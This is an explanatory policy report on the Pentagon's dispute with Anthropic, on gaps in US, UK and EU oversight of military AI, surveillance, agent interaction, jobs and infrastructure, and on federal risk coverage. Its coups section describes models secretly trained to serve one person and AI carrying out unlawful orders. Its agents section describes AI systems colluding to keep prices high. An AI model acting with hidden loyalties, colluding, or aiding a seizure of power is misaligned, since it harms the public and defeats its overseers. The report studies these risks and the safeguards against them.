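Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She noted that the department had kept negotiating after the ban and that other officials were discussing how to use Mythos, neither of which fitted well with a real fear of sabotage.

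The appeals court accepted that Anthropic probably meant well but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was meant for saboteurs, not for a contractor that openly enforces its terms, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to Hegseth's demands and risking the label.

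On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company as saying the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them, while civilian agencies may use it. Even the NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department, kept working with Anthropic after the ban, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

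### A limit that nobody monitored

Neither court decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or who should oversee such use. Judge Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Even if Anthropic wins everything it has asked for and the label is removed, the Pentagon can still buy a model without the two restrictions from another supplier. Hegseth had told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

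The restrictions were also weak while they lasted. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called them "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically, read the military's prompts or directly see how the department used the model. If an analyst had used Claude to profile those ten million phone owners, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from press reports.

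Hegseth fairly objected to a company holding "veto power" over the military. Voters did not choose Amodei, and a supplier's conditions can change with its management or its need for money. These are reasons to have public rules and public overseers. But the January memorandum replaced contractual limits with the department's own view of what is lawful, and did not change outside checks.

### Who watches the Pentagon

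The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. Under it, certain autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. The weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

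The directive expressly excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. It therefore does not require review of an AI agent that breaks into a foreign power grid on its own, although the result could kill people. It does not cover surveillance software either. The directive covers only one of the two uses that Anthropic refused, autonomous weapons. The reviewers of those weapons work for the secretary who wants to buy them.

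Congress created a more independent check in 1983, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. It examines whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to both Congress and the secretary. In May 2025 Hegseth cut it from 94 people to 46, saying that it duplicated work done elsewhere. The Arms Control Association reports that the department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The office has a clear mandate to test a drone that picks its own targets, and access to the drone, but the department has deliberately reduced its capacity to do so.

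The Defense Department's inspector general can audit almost anything the department does, including its AI programmes, and in 2020 reviewed how it protected its AI data. But the law lets the secretary stop an audit that needs access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence, as long as he explains why to Congress. Trump dismissed the inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general.

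The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board oversees bulk surveillance, and its mandate covers counterterrorism programmes. In January 2025, Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving too few members to open new investigations. Even with all its seats filled, the board would not clearly have authority over a programme that profiled Americans for a purpose other than counterterrorism.

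### What Congress may add

The armed services and intelligence committees in Congress have the strongest legal powers of any outside overseer. Members can read classified material, demand documents and refuse to fund a programme. They have used the annual defence bill to propose new rules on AI.

On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would put the directive's review process into law. The draft would require that operators be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, and that the system record how it selected targets. The department would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose a nuclear target. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in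 defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

The committee gave the job of checking these weapons to the testing office that Hegseth had halved. Unless Congress also restores its funding, the office will have to carry out a wider mandate with fewer people.

The draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than other bills that Democratic senators proposed. If the aim is to fill gaps, it should be more specific about surveillance than about weapons, because autonomous weapons already had a directive and a review process, while AI surveillance had neither. The draft's approach may still be easier to agree on, since the Republican majority accepted the weapons rules and the committee as a whole wants the military to make full use of these systems.

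None of this was law by mid-October. The full House had passed its defence bill, but only the committee had approved the Senate's, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong protections into the final bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

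### The British overseers

The UK oversees surveillance more closely than military AI. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, leads a team that inspects how MI5, MI6, GCHQ and the police use intrusive powers such as intercepting messages. Judges in the same office must approve the most intrusive warrants. An agency that used an AI model to analyse intercepted messages would therefore have to answer to inspectors who can see its records, whereas Anthropic could never see the Pentagon's records.

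The commissioner's mandate depends on which powers an agency uses, and agencies can use AI to learn a great deal from data that they don't need a warrant to use. In 2024 Parliament loosened the rules for large datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, such as public records. The agencies wanted these datasets partly to train AI tools. A judge must still approve the categories of data, but the agencies can then add individual datasets more freely.

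Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the intelligence agencies' policies, spending and past operations, but not normally current ones. Its chairman, Lord Beamish, warned in May 2025 that the committee was badly short of staff, and objected that the Cabinet Office, part of the government it scrutinises, controlled its resources.

The Ministry of Defence issued rules on dependable AI for the armed forces in November 2024. Project teams must assess the risks of an AI system and name the people responsible for it. As with the American directive, the ministry checks its own compliance. The House of Commons Defence Committee can question ministers, but its main report on AI, in January 2025, was mostly about whether Britain was adopting the technology fast enough. No independent inspector has the specific job of examining British military AI, so the commissioner has no real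 counterpart for the armed forces.

### How AI could help a few people take power

Rulers need soldiers to obey, clerks to process the arrests, and engineers to keep the telephones working. In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to take over the government and failed, partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems did these jobs, a plotter would need to persuade fewer people.

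Suppose a plot needs 100 officials, each has a 5% chance of refusing, and a single refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI replaces 90 of the officials, the chance rises to 0.95^10, or about 60%. Real refusals are not independent, because people watch what their colleagues do, and a plot can survive a few refusals. But with fewer participants, there are also fewer people who could warn a journalist or a judge beforehand.

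Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that the use of AI to seize power is a serious risk, and describe three ways it could happen. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to work normally for customers while secretly serving one person's interests. Or a company's leaders could keep the AI systems that are best at hacking, planning or weapons design for themselves. They recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, that outsiders test models for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole use of the most capable systems.

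Some AI executives share this worry. In a January 2026 essay, which Judge Lin quotes in part, Amodei called for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". He included AI companies among the possible offenders. The same month, Anthropic published a constitution describing how its model Claude should behave. The constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, on the grounds set out above that such attempts have always needed many willing people.

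Critics can argue that constitutions already guard against leaders who use AI to seize or abuse power. A coup is a crime, courts can strike down unlawful orders, and voters can remove a leader who abuses AI. Critics can also argue that an extra monitoring body might itself be used against political opponents, and that current AI can't patrol a street or guard a prison, so any plot in the near future would still need many people.

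South Korea gives both sides some support. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, the National Assembly voted it down within hours, and the Constitutional Court later removed him from office. The constitution worked, but the court noted that the assembly could vote in time partly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. An AI system used to run the cameras, lock the doors and cut off the members' phones would have carried out its orders fully unless somebody had trained it not to.

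Training models to refuse unlawful orders revives the Pentagon's complaint that a private company gets a say in what the state can do. A soldier who refuses such an order uses his own judgment, but a model's refusals depend on how its developer trained it. A contract for "any lawful use" avoids this problem by letting the government decide what is lawful, but in a coup the government, or part of it, is breaking the law. Publishing the rules for refusal and letting an outside body test them would reduce both dangers. Neither the June order nor the White House Accord provides for this.

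### Whether anyone has the job

Public mandates hardly mention the danger. It is not among the UK AI Security Institute's six subjects or the four risks that every signatory of the EU's safety code must assess. The UK's *Chronic Risks Analysis* comes closest but deals mostly with the bargaining power of large technology companies. The pilot that rated responses to concentrated power was a research exercise with no official standing.

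Testing for secret loyalties is the part of the necessary work closest to what a safety institute already does. The US Commerce Department's testing centre is responsible for looking for backdoors, which include secret loyalties, but only in foreign adversaries' AI systems. This part of its mandate would not cover an American model that an American executive had trained to serve him.

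## Risks that US federal documents seldom mention

US federal documents rarely discuss several AI risks, including the concentration of power. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) counts how many of 684 documents mention each of 24 risks. Twenty-one documents mention the concentration of power, and only nine mention interaction among AI systems.

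A count of documents is an imperfect guide to mandates, because a body can be responsible for a risk that few documents mention. The UK has assigned an institute to study AI's effects on jobs, and the US has promised a research hub on the same subject. Researchers have studied interactions among AI systems, but neither country seems to have given any body an explicit duty to monitor them across the economy.

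### How the researchers counted

MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and several partners produced the study. Its documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, and include bills, laws, executive orders and agency guidance. Each document's last major step, such as its proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026.

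A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored every document from 1 to 3 on each risk. A score of 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk, 2 means it mentions the risk briefly, and 3 means it sets out explicit measures, usually in a paragraph or more. The model also scored how well each document covered 14 sectors of the economy. The MIT team chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing several models with human experts on six documents, a small test for a job that produced about 26,000 scores.

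These are the four risks that the most documents mention, and seven of those that the fewest mention:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Failure of governance | 267 | 107 |
| Unreliable AI | 261 | 71 |
| Races between developers or states | 251 | 41 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
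| Inequality and worse employment | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Interaction among AI systems | 9 | 1 |
| Welfare of AI systems | 0 | 0 |

"Devaluation of human effort" refers to AI reproducing art, writing, code or inventions so easily that it undermines the people and industries that depend on them. "AI pursuing its own goals" is the closest category to loss of control, but its count of 38 documents somewhat understates official interest in that subject. Another of the 24 categories, "dangerous capabilities", includes AI systems that deceive people or copy themselves, and 123 documents mention it.

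The counts for misuse are harder to interpret because the study's appendix prints the definitions for fraud and for cyberattacks and weapons under each other's headings. One heading has 160 documents and the other has 112.

Hung and colleagues suggest that officials write more about risks that fit an existing regulatory category, such as privacy, and less about harms that are technically or politically complicated, build up gradually, or have no obvious body in charge. That explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

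### The expert survey

To judge whether the documents focus on the right areas, the team compared them with a survey in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, 272 experts rated, among other things, how vulnerable each sector was to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). They gave their ratings anonymously over three rounds and could revise them after reading one another's reasons.

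The experts also estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe within five years. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society. The experts put the chance above 10% for five risks, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. Two were dangerous capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. Federal documents seldom mention the other three, which were environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and the concentration of power (11%).

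I would not read too much into the percentages for economic risks. A loss of $100 billion is about a third of one percent of annual US output, so a mild recession could count as a catastrophe, while a million deaths is a far higher threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and that experts may have imagined different precautions.

Dependence on chatbots falls under "overreliance and unsafe use", which 82 federal documents mention. The experts ranked it 20th for severity, but it came eighth when they chose the three risks that concerned them most. A government that relied only on the severity ranking would have little reason to study it.

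### Breadth, depth and divergence

Hung and colleagues define a risk's breadth as the share of all documents that mention it, and its depth as the share of those documents that cover it in detail. Security flaws in AI systems have a breadth of 49% (332 of 684) and a depth of 22% (73 of 332). Interaction among AI systems has a breadth of 1.3% (9 of 684) and a depth of 11% (1 of 9). If one more of those nine documents covered the risk in detail, its depth would double.

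The divergence score compares how vulnerable experts think a sector is to a risk with how often documents that mention the risk also mention the sector. Suppose experts rate finance 4 out of 5 for vulnerability to some risk. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 converts the rating to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. If 100 documents mention the risk and 20 of them also mention finance, finance's share is 0.20. The divergence is 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55.

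The actual divergence for fraud is higher, at 0.80. This is the experts' rating for finance (5 out of 5, rescaled to 1) minus the share of documents on fraud that mention finance (only 20%, or 0.20).

A sector's score is the square root of the average of its 24 squared divergences, which gives extra weight to large gaps. With only two risks, gaps of 0.4 and 0.4 would give a score of 0.4, whereas gaps of 0.1 and 0.7 would give 0.5, though the average gap is the same.

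A second version of the score includes depth by replacing the share with the square root of the product of share and depth. Depth is first raised slightly so that it is never zero. If none of the 20 documents on finance gave any detail, the divergence in the example would rise from 0.55 to 0.61, but if five of them did, it would fall to 0.50. The two versions are therefore better for ranking sectors than for measuring how much depth changes a gap.

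Finance has the largest gap on both versions of the measure. Experts considered it extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, but only 93 documents mention finance, compared with 415 that mention national security. Health care also scores badly once the measure includes depth of coverage.

### Attention is not protection

The study counts a bill that died in committee the same as a statute. It also doesn't weight documents by importance, so an enacted section about a research fellowship at the National Weather Service counts as much as a major executive order.

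AGORA mostly leaves out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. This probably exaggerates the gap in finance, because bank examiners get their main powers from such laws. Those powers are less helpful in dealing with banks' reliance on a shared model.

A positive divergence is also normal. Most vulnerability ratings are at least 3, which converts to 0.5, while most sectors appear in fewer than half the documents about any given risk. The divergence is therefore positive for most pairs of sector and risk, even if the government does its job well. Hung and colleagues say that the scores rank sectors and do not measure the size of any gap in regulation.

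A long document does not necessarily protect anyone either. An order can describe a risk in detail without giving any agency the money or powers to deal with it, and a short clause in an old law can be enough to let an inspector close a factory.

The June 2026 order on frontier models, the White House Accord and the bank examiners' framework all came after the study's cut-off. Including the order would have added little coverage of the risks at the bottom of the table, because it is mainly about hacking.

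### Agents that affect one another

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* divides the dangers of interacting AI systems into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but get in one another's way. In conflict, their goals differ and they fail to cooperate. In collusion, they cooperate in a way that harms others, for example by keeping prices high.

Agents that follow simple rules can also cause trouble when they interact. Suppose one bookseller's agent always charges 25% more than a rival, and the rival's agent always charges 1% less than the first. Each round multiplies the price by 1.25 × 0.99, or about 1.24, so a $20 book costs more than $1 million after 51 rounds. Either agent would look harmless if tested alone, which is why the Australian AI Safety Institute's *When AI agents interact* warns that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily a safe system.

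In the US, the Commerce Department's testing centre has done the most relevant work. In January 2026 it asked for advice on measuring and improving the security of AI agents, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). It then began an initiative on agent standards with the National Science Foundation and other federal partners, and the initiative's priorities include industry-led standards, as ExecutiveGov reported. Good standards could prevent some failures, but writing them is different from monitoring how thousands of deployed agents affect one another, and the centre's stated mission does not include such monitoring.

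The UK has a partial mandate to monitor instability among connected AI agents, because the Financial Policy Committee's duty to watch the whole financial system would cover trading agents. No body has the same explicit duty for agents that manage supply chains or book hospital appointments. The AI Security Institute describes this instability as a risk "just coming into view" and studies it, but is not required to.

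Competition authorities in all three jurisdictions can act against price-fixing. But cartel law generally requires some agreement or coordination between companies, and AI agents might learn to keep prices high without either.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is more explicit. It lists a model's tendency to collude or coordinate badly with other AI systems as a possible source of systemic risk that companies should consider. However, each company assesses its own model, and a failure may arise only when its agents interact with those of several other companies.

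Several organisations fund research but have no duty to monitor AI risk. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious and risky projects, is developing open-source tools that let AI agents deal with one another securely. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* also describes an arena where teams compete to test the tools. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned a study of agents that interact across organisations, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (August 2026), which maps selected risks and who could control them.

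The research funder Schmidt Sciences expects the market to solve some of these problems and others to "fall through the gaps". Its *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* invites proposals for ways to detect collusion and to trace a failure back to the agents responsible. It identifies the lack of realistic test environments as the first major bottleneck, so even a regulator with a mandate would lack some of the tools to carry it out.

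### Job losses in the UK

In January 2026 the UK government assigned economic displacement, a previously unassigned risk, to a new AI and Future of Work Unit, which it launched to "research and monitor" AI's effects on the economy and labour market (Markson, *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*, 2026). The UK Government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), published the same week, stated that the evidence was not yet sufficient to answer many of the most important policy questions.

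It was still somewhat unclear which part of government was responsible for assessing AI's effect on jobs. According to PoliticsHome, the employment minister, Diana Johnson, said that the Department for Work and Pensions had made "no current assessment" of AI's potential impact on employment, but that the government was closely monitoring the data. In February a member of the House of Lords asked whether the AI Security Institute had the expertise and resources to assess risks to the labour market. Lord Leong, answering for the government, pointed to the new unit instead, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2026).

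In June the unit became part of a new AI Economics Institute. The Treasury and the science department run the institute jointly, and the economist Simon Johnson chairs it. Its job is to assess AI's effects on productivity, labour markets and growth, including who gains and who loses. According to the UK Government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), the institute plans to produce regular indicators and dashboards for use across departments, and to study wages, profits and the power of large firms.

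The AI Economics Institute has a clear mandate to monitor, but it does not make policy. Like the AI Security Institute, it is based on a policy paper that ministers could replace. Much of its access to data also depends on companies' goodwill. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) says that more than 20 large companies have agreed to share data on their use of AI, and that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to collaborate. The government has its own tax and survey records, but in June it was still exploring which ones the institute could use.

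### Job losses in the US and the EU

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Labor Department to set up a research hub on AI and work, according to GovAI's *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts*. In April 2026 an official promised that the hub would launch in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). The department was still preparing it in June, according to CDO Magazine's *Labor Department to Launch AI Workforce Hub With New Economic Data Insights* (2026). In July the department's web page still described the hub in the future tense.

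The U.S. Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* names 41 founding partners that have promised to share data and insights. They include Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Walmart, but not Anthropic. The plan gives the department an assignment, but no law requires the department to keep the hub running.

A bipartisan bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would change that and would also make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. It had not become law by late July, when senators held a hearing on AI and work. Most of the experts there played down the danger of mass unemployment, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, said the figures for young workers in fields exposed to AI looked more like slower hiring than layoffs, and that some of the slowdown may have begun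 before the main generative models came out.

If she is right, the bill's layoff rule could miss much of the effect. Suppose a company has 1,000 clerks, a tenth of them leave each year, and it uses AI instead of replacing them. After five years it has about 590 clerks and has laid off nobody, so it has nothing to disclose. Palagashvili suggested that employers add workers' occupations to the wage records they already file, which would show the drop in clerks.

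California's employment department launched a tracker of AI-related job losses in June without waiting for Congress (Moon, 2026, *California launches tracker for AI-related job losses*).

The EU agency Eurofound studies working conditions and labour markets, so AI's effects on jobs fall within its remit. The AI Act adds little to this. It regulates AI that employers use to hire and manage people, which protects applicants from faulty screening tools, but it does not require anyone to count the jobs lost to AI.

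### AI risks to critical infrastructure

The US government once asked agencies to assess AI risks across much of the economy. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, such as water, electricity and food supplies, to evaluate the risks in their sectors and report every year. They sent the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 17 assessments.

The Government Accountability Office's December 2024 review found that none of the 17 agency risk assessments was complete. The auditors checked for six basic activities, including documenting a method, identifying risks and choosing ways to reduce them, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges DHS to Update AI Risk Assessment Guidance, Template*. Every agency listed uses of AI, but none measured both the likelihood of an event and the harm it would do, so none could fully match its precautions to its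 risks.

The agencies had a mandate, but they had only 90 days for the first assessments, and DHS's instructions left out some of the activities. DHS issued a better template in August 2024, but it still did not fully explain how to identify risks and their likelihood. The Government Accountability Office asked DHS to fix this quickly, and DHS agreed.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, ending its requirement for annual assessments. That March he ordered a review of infrastructure policy, and DHS paused the related work. The auditors' recommendation was still open in February 2026. At that point DHS expected to finish the guidance by March 31, 2027, more than two years after agreeing to it.
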